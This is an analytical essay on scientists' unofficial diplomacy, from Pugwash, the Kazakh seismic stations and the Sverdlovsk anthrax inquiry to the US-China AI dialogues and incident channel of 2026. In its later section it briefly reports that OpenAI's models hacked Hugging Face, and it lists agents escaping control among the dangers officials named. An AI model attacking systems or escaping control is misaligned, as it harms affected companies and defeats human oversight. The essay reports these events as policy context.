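Even a sympathetic reader should not think it very likely that the meetings were decisive. Suppose Soviet leaders were equally likely to have written off missile defence or to still have hopes for it. If they had written it off, the treaty would have happened without the scientists' warnings. If they still had hopes, somebody had to warn them, but American officials or independent Soviet critics might have done so. If there was an even chance that nobody else would have succeeded, the probability that the treaty depended on the meetings is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. It can exceed 50% only if the leaders probably still believed in the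 technology.

A 25% chance of having made the ABM Treaty possible is still impressive for a series of scientific meetings, though how impressive depends on what the treaty achieved. It was part of the first major agreement between the two countries to limit their nuclear forces, it made later negotiations easier, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But neither country was about to build a nationwide defence against the other's full force, and the Soviet stock of warheads continued to grow quickly after 1972. The accompanying freeze on offensive missiles may have mattered more, but there is little sign that Pugwash influenced it.

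Scholars also study this case because a treaty followed, which political scientists call selecting on the outcome. The case can therefore show how scientists might influence a government and how much they might achieve at best, but not how often they succeed.

### What evaluations of unofficial talks have found

Founders Pledge discusses only one statistical estimate, Böhmelt's factor of 1.2 for adding unofficial mediation to official mediation. Böhmelt also found that official mediators generally did better than unofficial ones. He studied mediation in conflicts, which differs from persuading a rival's scientists about a weapon.

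The 1.2 figure could also arise if unofficial talks had no effect. Suppose there are 100 easy conflicts, in which official mediation succeeds 60% of the time, and 100 hard ones, in which it succeeds 30% of the time. Private organisers arrange talks in 60 of the easy conflicts and 30 of the hard ones, and the talks change nothing. Mediators would then settle 45 of the 90 conflicts with unofficial talks (50%) and 45 of the 110 without them (about 41%), a ratio of about 1.2. Böhmelt's result may reflect a real benefit, but a difference of this size in where organisers could hold talks would also produce it.

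Some supporters rely instead on psychological research on contact between groups. A 2006 review of many studies found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounted for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge chose not to base its case on this research. Many of the original experiments studied students of different races, and rival governments may have real conflicts of interest that friendlier feelings would not remove.

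A cleaner test would be hard to design. Nobody can randomly assign talks to rival states, and great powers have held few long-running dialogues. Governments tend to let their scientists travel when they are already inclined to negotiate, so talks and agreements would appear together even if neither caused the other. Secrecy hides the advice that participants give afterwards. A researcher could list every major dialogue, including those that led nowhere. Comparing Pugwash with the Dartmouth conferences, which began in 1960 and also brought Americans and Soviets together, could not isolate the effect of either, because both series ran in the same years and sought to influence the same two governments.

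Some participants think that researchers are looking for the wrong thing. In *Ruth Adams (Pugwash), 1995*, Spencer (1995) asked Adams, who had been involved in Pugwash from the start, whether she remembered encounters that had influenced policy. Adams replied that it was better to ask what had happened over the years since 1957, and that Pugwash had kept alive "a spirit of international community". She may well be right, but that kind of influence is almost impossible to distinguish from a general improvement in relations.

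Funders may not need a precise estimate. A dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge, so a funder could reasonably pay for many that achieve nothing if one of them might help to produce a treaty. This reasoning depends on how large and how frequent the rare successes are, and on how much harm the failures do, and nobody has good figures for any of these.

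### Eight years, and why some later attempts were faster

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, eight years and four months after the Udaipur conference. Millionshchikov had changed his mind within a year of the conference. Most of the delay came after that, while the leaders were unconvinced or the two governments had not yet begun negotiating.

The scientists needed access to people who could make decisions, and the Soviet system helped them. Evangelista argues that because power was concentrated in the general secretary and the Politburo, an outsider who won their support could prevail over the military and the weapons industry. That concentration of power would also have left the scientists helpless if the leaders had refused to listen. The scientists also needed to meet repeatedly, since one four-page paper had not persuaded Millionshchikov. Finally, they needed an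 opportunity, which came when Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an agreement with Washington for other reasons. Kubbig lists similar conditions and adds that the scientists deliberately looked for interests the two countries shared.

After Reagan announced his plan for a space-based missile defence in March 1983, Evgeny Velikhov, who had succeeded both Artsimovich and Millionshchikov in their posts, formed a committee of Soviet scientists. He told von Hippel that he wanted to reopen the old discussion with the roles reversed, with Soviet scientists using American colleagues to convince Washington that missile defence was a mistake. In 1986 the committee published a book in Russian and English that described cheap ways to defeat such a system. Angry Soviet citizens wrote letters demanding that the government prosecute the committee's members for giving away secrets.

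Von Hippel, who worked with the committee, judges that it had a negligible direct effect on the American debate. Its members had more success at home, where they helped persuade Gorbachev, who knew Velikhov personally, to say that he would answer Reagan's system with countermeasures instead of copying it. This difference fits the argument about access, though Gorbachev also had good reason to prefer countermeasures because they were cheaper.

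Committees from the two countries' academies of sciences began meeting in June 1981, and Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the American physicist Richard Garwin. By August 1983, according to von Hippel, the talks had helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing these weapons. That month it proposed a treaty at the United Nations that borrowed a good deal from a draft by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. These steps took only a little over two years, but the Reagan administration did not want such a treaty, and the two countries never signed one.

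## What visiting scientists could check: earthquakes, warheads and anthrax

At Pugwash, scientists could exchange views but could show each other little. In the second half of the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists began to take measurements together on Soviet soil, partly with instruments the Americans had brought. Reagan's officials argued that nobody could verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev had treated inspectors as spies. If private scientists set up the instruments and got good readings, both governments would learn that the check worked, and Washington would learn that Moscow could tolerate it, without either government having to agree to inspection first.

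Visitors who take their own measurements are harder to deceive than visitors who only listen to their hosts. The hosts can still decide where the visitors go and how long they stay, but to distort the measurements they have to change or hide what is being measured. Soviet doctors who discussed an anthrax outbreak with American scientists in the same years would have needed only a consistent story to mislead them.

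### Velikhov's access to Gorbachev

Both joint measurements depended on Evgeny Velikhov and the group he had formed in 1983, the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. According to von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, its other leaders were the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, who presented a weekly science programme on Soviet television; the military historian Andrei Kokoshin; and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the Space Research Institute. All four spoke fluent English. The committee wrote to American scientists to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) replied that it had not, and the two groups began to visit each other.

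In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. He became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader three months later, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). Velikhov could therefore take a proposal straight to the leader, which few earlier Soviet participants in unofficial talks could do.

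In February 1987 he suggested inviting Americans to Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan, where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union had lasers that could attack satellites. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) summarises Kremlin papers in which staff warned that the visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. The Central Committee refused within five days. Von Hippel, chairman of the FAS, knew that the reformers around Gorbachev wanted him to lend outside support to proposals they already favoured.

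### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked Reagan to do the same. Reagan declined, partly because his officials said nobody could verify a halt. That autumn Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group might monitor the Soviet test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had a similar idea and wrote to both leaders early in 1986. The Soviet foreign ministry rejected his idea. Von Hippel recalls that Cochran was ready to give up until Jeremy Stone of the FAS suggested that he try the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

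In May Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow, where three groups presented plans. An American government seismologist's plan needed Washington's support, and an international group of legislators would go ahead only if Reagan joined the halt. Only the council could start at once, and on 28 May its chairman, Adrian DeWind, signed an agreement with Velikhov to put three stations around each country's main test site.

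The American seismologists began work in Kazakhstan on 9 July. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved the agreement in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which has the same date. The party leaders put Velikhov in charge and told their propaganda department to arrange a newspaper interview and a television report. Velikhov later told von Hippel that many Politburo members had objected, and that when Gorbachev asked whether to let the project proceed he had answered, "Sorry boss, they [the NRDC] are already here!" The story probably exaggerates how far he had forced the decision. The approval cites a memo of 25 June whose signatories included the defence minister and a senior KGB official, so the leaders had considered the project before the equipment arrived. The military still opposed it strongly, according to Hoffman, and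 obtained a condition that the Americans would turn off their monitors if Soviet testing resumed.

Seismologists can tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion puts more of its energy into rapid vibrations. In a Norwegian station's record from September 1979, a distant earthquake hides everything else at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations per second, but at 3.2 to 5.2 a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, stands out clearly. Von Hippel showed this record to Gorbachev in July 1986. Von Hippel's 2013 article calls the explosion chemical, but the 2026 article he wrote with Sagdeev and Cochran calls it nuclear. The disagreement points to a limit of the method, because seismic waves can show that something exploded without showing whether the explosion was chemical or nuclear.

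The Americans first put portable seismometers on the surface at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu. In 1987 they replaced these with more sensitive instruments in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less noise. *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Амрамина и Пилипенко, 2018), a Russian history of the project, puts the stations 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site, although von Hippel gives 100. The Soviet Union was not testing at first, so the stations recorded background tremors and quarry blasts. In September 1987 the two teams set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons, and the stations detected all of them. Two minutes before one explosion the recorder began to move, and many onlookers thought the charge had gone off early. The American seismologist H. Eissler recognised at once that it was a distant earthquake.

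Амрамина and Пилипенко report that three such stations could detect explosions down to about 10 tons and locate them to within three to five kilometres. The project also helped to answer an old accusation. American officials had said that some Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty, because they produced such strong seismic waves. The rock under the Kazakh site carries waves much better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a signal more than twice as large. Амрамина and Пилипенко belong to the institute that supplied the Soviet seismologists, but they concede that specialists already knew most of this. The project's main achievement was to show it to politicians and the public.

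A government that wanted to cheat could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. This weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 in an American trial in 1966 and about 30 in a Soviet trial in 1976, though opponents of a ban said the factor could reach 300. With the muffling measured in the trials, a one-kiloton test would look like an explosion of 17 to 33 tons, which the three stations could still detect. At a factor of 300 it would look like about 3 tons, and they might miss it. A government could also test elsewhere, since the three stations covered only one site. Cochran estimated that monitoring the whole Soviet Union would take about 25 stations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts to Visit U.S. in A-Test Monitoring Effort* (1986). After Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, the military's condition kept the Americans from recording the explosions they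 most wanted to measure.

### How Washington reacted

The project embarrassed the administration, which had made verification its main public objection to a test ban. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide to Richard Perle at the Pentagon, said afterwards that Perle liked to call verification a "showstopper" and that the council was trying to undermine that argument. The administration also wanted to test warheads for new missiles, a reason that had less public appeal. Showing that a limit can be checked does not persuade a government that objects to the limit itself, but it forces that government to give its other reasons.

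In November 1986 Soviet seismologists came to choose station sites near the Nevada test site. The State Department would let them visit the sites only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, a device that measures the force of a large explosion from close by. They refused and had to choose the sites from documents. Cochran said that officials "might as well have invited the Kirov Ballet". A State Department spokesman replied that only governments could resolve issues so important to national security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Testing Verification*, the restrictions delayed the Soviet fieldwork by a year, and the Nevada stations did not open until 1988. But DeWind used his contacts in the administration to speed up the export permits, and NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) mentions "quiet encouragement" from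 inside the executive branch.

On 8 August 1986, a month after the Americans began work in Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for a year for nuclear tests above one kiloton, as long as the Soviet Union also refrained from them. Christopher Paine, the congressional aide who devised the measure, remembers it as "an absolute shock to the system" in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate that autumn, and Congress did not force a halt to testing until 1992. The council credited its project with winning over moderates. It may have won over some, but the Soviet Union had already stopped testing a year earlier, and the Chernobyl disaster that April had made nuclear dangers vivid.

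The project changed Soviet policy on inspection more than it changed American policy. In 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer of three inspections a year. Under the project, Americans ran instruments inside the Soviet Union more than a year before the INF Treaty provided for official inspectors. In June 1990 the two governments signed a protocol to the 1974 treaty that allowed on-site inspection of tests and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country.

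Reagan never accepted a test ban, but his administration agreed to measure nuclear explosions jointly, and in August 1988 Soviet scientists were in Nevada for an American test. Hosts on both sides still worried about what visitors might take home. The month before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*, Soviet inspectors found soil and rock from their test site in crates that three Americans had packed.

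### A warhead on the cruiser Slava

In the talks on long-range weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ships. The Americans answered that nobody could tell them from conventional ones. In December 1987 Gorbachev claimed that Soviet instruments could detect nuclear weapons on ships without anyone going aboard. Two months later, members of the Committee of Soviet Scientists came to a joint workshop with a paper that found no technical basis for his claim. This is good evidence that they were not just repeating the official line. The committee's joint study with the FAS, *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), found that detectors could pick up an ordinary unshielded warhead from tens of metres away.

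Velikhov and Cochran agreed in 1988 to try this on a real warhead. According to Cochran's *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011), Gorbachev overruled strenuous objections from Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory. On 5 July 1989 the cruiser Slava was anchored off Yalta with one nuclear-armed missile in a launch tube; the navy had removed all the others.

Each isotope of uranium and plutonium emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures those energies precisely can identify the isotope. The Americans placed a germanium detector on the tube, about 73 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. A KGB officer stood over them to enforce a ten-minute limit. They also collected data during set-up and calibration, which gave them about 24 minutes of data in total.

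The detector recorded 393 gamma rays a second above the warhead, 36 above the empty tube beside it and 11 on the deck 27 metres in front. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons. They estimated that they could have done so from up to about four metres, but not much farther, because the signal weakens with the square of the distance. After subtracting a background of about 22 counts a second on the tube, the warhead accounted for about 371. That would fall to about 12 at four metres and 2 at ten metres, while the background varied by a factor of about two from place to place on the ship.

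A Soviet team did better, detecting the warhead from 70 metres with a large neutron detector on a helicopter. Soviet scientists later told Cochran that they had used such helicopters to spy on American ships. Two other Soviet instruments missed the warhead.

The hosts had told the Americans that there was one warhead and where it was. The empty tube gave some check on this, but the experiment could not show that inspectors would find a hidden warhead. Scientists from both countries agreed that a shielded warhead, or one stored near a reactor, would be very hard to detect. Fetter and colleagues thought that inspectors could discover shielding in a launch tube by looking inside, and that the Slava's crew could not easily move a missile at sea. Even so, radiation measurements can prove a warhead's presence much more easily than its absence, and a ban on nuclear missiles at sea would require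 proof of absence.

Soviet officials feared that the readings would reveal how the warhead worked. The American team tried to work out its design and found that many models, with three to six kilograms of plutonium, fitted the data. They concluded that short measurements from a few positions would not expose sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories later disputed this. Cochran heard that scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had compared the readings with their library of American designs and identified the general type of warhead, though he did not think this harmed Soviet security. Weapons designers may therefore learn much more from such readings than university physicists can.

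The readings also showed traces of uranium-232, which meant that the Soviet Union had made at least some of the warhead's uranium from reprocessed reactor fuel. The hosts had not mentioned this. Fetter and colleagues suggested building detectors that record only a few narrow bands of energy, so that inspectors could confirm a warhead while learning less about it.

The experiment had little direct effect on policy. That September the two governments agreed to set the cruise-missile question aside and proceed with the rest of the talks. Cochran urged Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships if the Soviets did the same. Powell replied in December with three objections, including that nobody had found an effective way to verify their removal. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would remove the weapons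 anyway, and Gorbachev followed eight days later. Neither insisted on a treaty or joint verification.

Velikhov also took Americans to see disputed sites. In September 1987 members of Congress and Cochran visited a radar near Krasnoyarsk, whose location in the middle of Siberia violated the ABM Treaty. They took over 1,000 photographs and saw that it was an early-warning radar, poorly suited to directing a missile defence. The CIA had secretly reported much the same the year before, so the visit mainly informed Congress and the public. In 1989 Velikhov finally got the Americans into Sary Shagan, where they found only weak lasers.

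### Tainted meat in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax is a bacterial disease of livestock that people can catch by handling infected animals, eating their meat or, more rarely, breathing in spores. The city had a military biological facility, Compound 19. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but the convention does not provide for routine inspections. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

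Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969. He had also challenged an American accusation that Soviet allies were spraying toxins in South-East Asia, arguing that the "yellow rain" was bee droppings. He asked to take independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986 the Soviet government instead invited him to Moscow to talk to doctors who had dealt with the anthrax outbreak. Two years later Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States. They described 79 intestinal cases, 64 of them fatal, and 17 milder cases that affected the skin. Meselson found the account plausible.

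He had reasons for his judgement. Animals south of the city had died of anthrax that spring, and people had fallen ill over about six weeks, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores. But he relied on his hosts for nearly all his information about the patients.

In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, said that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Meselson took a team to the city the next month, and the researchers returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue from 42 autopsies. All 42 victims had the chest lymph node damage that inhaled spores cause. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin interviewed families about where the victims had lived and worked, and the team compared an official list of the dead with gravestones.

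Meselson, Guillemin and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in November 1994. They had identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind blew in that direction on 2 April. Tainted meat would have caused cases wherever its buyers lived. Some victims fell ill as much as six weeks after 2 April, so the length of the outbreak was consistent with a single release.

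By the test used here, the earlier meetings backfired, because they gave the Soviet government an American expert's support for a false explanation while it was still running a secret biological weapons programme. Some of the doctors may have believed what they said, which would have made them more convincing.

### What the hosts controlled

| | Seismic stations, 1986–88 | The Slava, 1989 | Sverdlovsk meetings, 1986–88 | Sverdlovsk fieldwork, 1992–93 |
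|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Months near the test site, but not inside it | One day on one ship, with a ten-minute limit | None to the city | The city and nearby villages, but not Compound 19 |
| Instruments and samples | American instruments, which the hosts could have turned off | American and Soviet detectors, and a warhead the hosts chose | The hosts' records and photographs | Tissue that local doctors had saved |
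| Witnesses | Hardly needed | Hosts who said where the warhead was | Doctors the government chose | Families and local doctors |
| What the hosts could fake | Little near the site, though they could test elsewhere | The absence of a warhead, but hardly its presence | Almost everything | Very little, because the sources were independent |

The Soviet government also controlled access in 1986 and 1989, so a visit can be useful even when the hosts control access. The seismologists could trust their records because the hosts could not stop waves from an explosion travelling through rock. On the Slava, the hosts would have needed real uranium-235 and plutonium-239 to imitate a warhead. In 1992 nobody could have arranged for the victims' homes, the dead sheep and an old weather record to point to the same compound.

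Genuine evidence can also mislead if the hosts choose which parts to show. Of the 42 victims whose autopsies Abramova and Grinberg had saved, 39 also had bleeding in the gut, because the bacteria had spread through the blood. A doctor could have used authentic photographs of those intestines to support the story about meat, though the lymph nodes from the same bodies would have refuted it. In 1988 that tissue was still in Sverdlovsk, where Meselson had asked to go.

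## The channels between the United States and China on AI

Contacts between the United States and China on AI have so far consisted almost entirely of talk, with nothing comparable to the seismometers in Kazakhstan. Private experts began meeting in 2019. Officials met in 2024, stopped, and resumed in 2026. The table lists the main public channels. A back channel like the one between Kissinger and Dobrynin would not appear in it, because the people using it would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

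| Channel | Kind | Who takes part | What is known of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Track II | Security experts, some of them former officials | Running since 2019 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Track II | Mostly computer scientists | Meetings since October 2023, with public statements |
| Geneva talks | Official | White House and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | One round, in May 2024 |
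| US-China dialogue on AI | Official | US Treasury; the Chinese vice premier for economic affairs | First exchange in September 2026, the next due in November |
| Incident channel | Official | Not announced | Agreed in September 2026, with no announced opening |
| Leaders' meetings | Official | The two presidents | Three in 2026, with a fourth due in December |

### The unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing run a dialogue on AI and national security. Its early leaders included John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In December 2020 they published a pair of essays in the magazine *Noema* on how the two countries could reduce the risks of military AI. The meetings are Track II by the definitions used here, but people with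 such government contacts can easily brief serving officials when they get home.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines", including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September they urged governments to prepare for emergencies together by registering advanced models and agreeing on warning signs that would trigger action.

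AI companies have taken part in unofficial talks. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, without publicity. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research organisation, has also convened experts from the two countries. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, reportedly counted twelve of them.

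Twelve dialogues give fewer than twelve independent chances to influence a government, because the field is small and the same people attend several of them. If each independent route from a dialogue to a decision-maker had a 10% chance a year of changing an official position, twelve routes would give a 72% chance that at least one succeeds in a given year. If all twelve dialogues depended on the same three well-connected advisers, there would be only three routes, and the chance would be 27%.

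No public record shows that any of these talks changed a government's position. In September 2026 Xi Jinping told reporters at the White House that AI must always develop under human control. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that this closely matched what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council the day before. But Xi was repeating a standard Chinese phrase. China had used almost the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month the International Dialogues first met.

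By the test used here, the unofficial talks have had no demonstrated effect, though they may have taught participants what the other side means by words like "control" and "incident". Brookings hosted a discussion in October 2026 on practical steps for the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). If officials take up some of those steps, historians may be able to trace them more easily than what Soviet scientists told the Politburo after Pugwash.

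### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to start official talks on AI. The two delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North American department led the Chinese one.

Each government then published its own account. Washington said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions, meaning mainly the limits on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers. American officials had said beforehand that those policies were not open to negotiation. Their delegation had come to discuss the risks of AI systems, and nobody in it could settle the Chinese grievance. The two governments never held a second round under Biden.

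The Geneva talks had no effect by the test used here. They did no great harm, though they may have confirmed each side's suspicion about why the other wanted to talk.

### Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a small advance, because Xi was publicly joining a commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made about their own weapons in 2022. The commitment was easy to make, since it included no means of verification and neither country was known to be planning anything different.

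An earlier hint of it came just before the California summit, when the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the two presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. They announced no such pledge. Someone in either government may have leaked the story to test reactions, or an official may have been too optimistic. Either way, both governments had cover because they could let the report pass without comment.

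Unofficial talks may have prepared the Lima statement, since the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue covered its subject and the participants had access to officials. But the idea was already public, American officials could raise it with Beijing themselves, and nobody has produced a record of a participant taking it to the Chinese government. The case resembles that of the Soviet scientists and missile defence, though historians of missile defence had more evidence.

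### Bessent's proposal to He Lifeng

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That summer, former American officials defended the idea by arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it is close to Khrushchev's objection that inspectors would be spies.

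The talks began four months later. On 20 September Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic relations with the United States, at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) lists trade before AI. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also presents the exchanges on AI as part of consultations on the economy and trade. Roytburg reports that China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI between the two countries, which leaves out the Geneva talks that diplomats had run.

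Moving the AI talks from diplomats to trade officials has one advantage. Chip controls, which American officials had refused to discuss in Geneva, are a normal topic for Bessent and He, so they could in principle bargain over them. But a dispute over tariffs or chips can also stop the AI talks, however serious the risks from AI are.

Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for such cooperation where both countries are vulnerable, as in cybersecurity, but saw mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles. On CNBC, Bessent said he wanted a hotline and protocols that would give the two sides a shared view of the main dangers, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups (summarised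 in Chinese in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue and a channel, but their texts differed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American one comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
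|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence." The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it in its own text. As with the American and Soviet texts of May 1971, the difference in wording could matter, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official who did not want to report an incident could say that the model involved was not superintelligent.

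### What the incident channel still lacks

The Washington summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The Chinese statement was one page long and gave little detail (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

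The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what such a text can contain. They signed it in September, while the SALT delegations were still arguing about submarines. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon would do everything it could to make it harmless. The two governments would send urgent messages over the hotline they had set up in 1963. The United States and China have so far promised only a line for AI, without specifying which incidents require notice or what each side must do.

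The hardest part is agreeing on what should trigger an alert. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. The Chinese wording, "AI incidents", would clearly have required an alert. Bessent's first proposal would have required one only if somebody in Washington judged that the attack affected national security. EconoTimes reports a third version, in which either side could send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover the attack if somebody judged it serious. China had a practical interest in whether such an attack required an alert, since Chinese companies publish models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive told the Security Council that his staff had fought off the attack with a Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models had blocked them.

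A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. The Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons, but private companies run the most capable American AI models and will usually know first. Bessent has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack, but not how quickly a company would have to tell the Treasury about the next one.

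A channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused the call, although the two ministries had a telephone line for this purpose. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title for "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and the refused call supports their argument. In September the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which may be more useful than the AI channel if an incident involves weapons.

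Silence on such a line is hard to interpret, as it is after a sounding. Suppose China has ten serious incidents in a year, notices six and reports three. Washington would receive the same three warnings if China had only three incidents and reported them all. Without an agreed trigger for reporting, the channel cannot help Washington tell a careful rival from a secretive one, though the three warnings would still be useful.

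The September agreement was an advance by the test used here because it made formal talks possible, but it will remain a small one until somebody can use the channel.

### Whether the November round took place

The talks in New York were meant to lead to a second exchange in Shenzhen, where Asian and Pacific leaders were gathering for a summit. On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue there to share methods of testing models and create the direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times.

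The signs beforehand were mixed. Bessent and He had spoken by video on 6 November. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), records serious concern about recent American restrictions but does not mention AI. On 12 November, a Chinese-language editorial in *China Daily* welcomed talks on AI risks but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting high-tech exports. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

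Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. That day, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, the other new body from the year's summits, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Chinese officials were therefore willing to publicise a working-level meeting, but neither they nor Bessent mentioned a session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. Most likely, no separate round of the dialogue took place in Shenzhen. The two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or they may hold a round around the time of the next summit, due in Miami in mid-December.

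The presidents did discuss AI. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added, "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, as already described, Bessent said there was an agreement to keep humans in charge of military decisions.

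Bessent described that agreement in two ways in one interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. The second version is much narrower. It would allow a drone to pick its own target in the middle of a battle, which the first would forbid.

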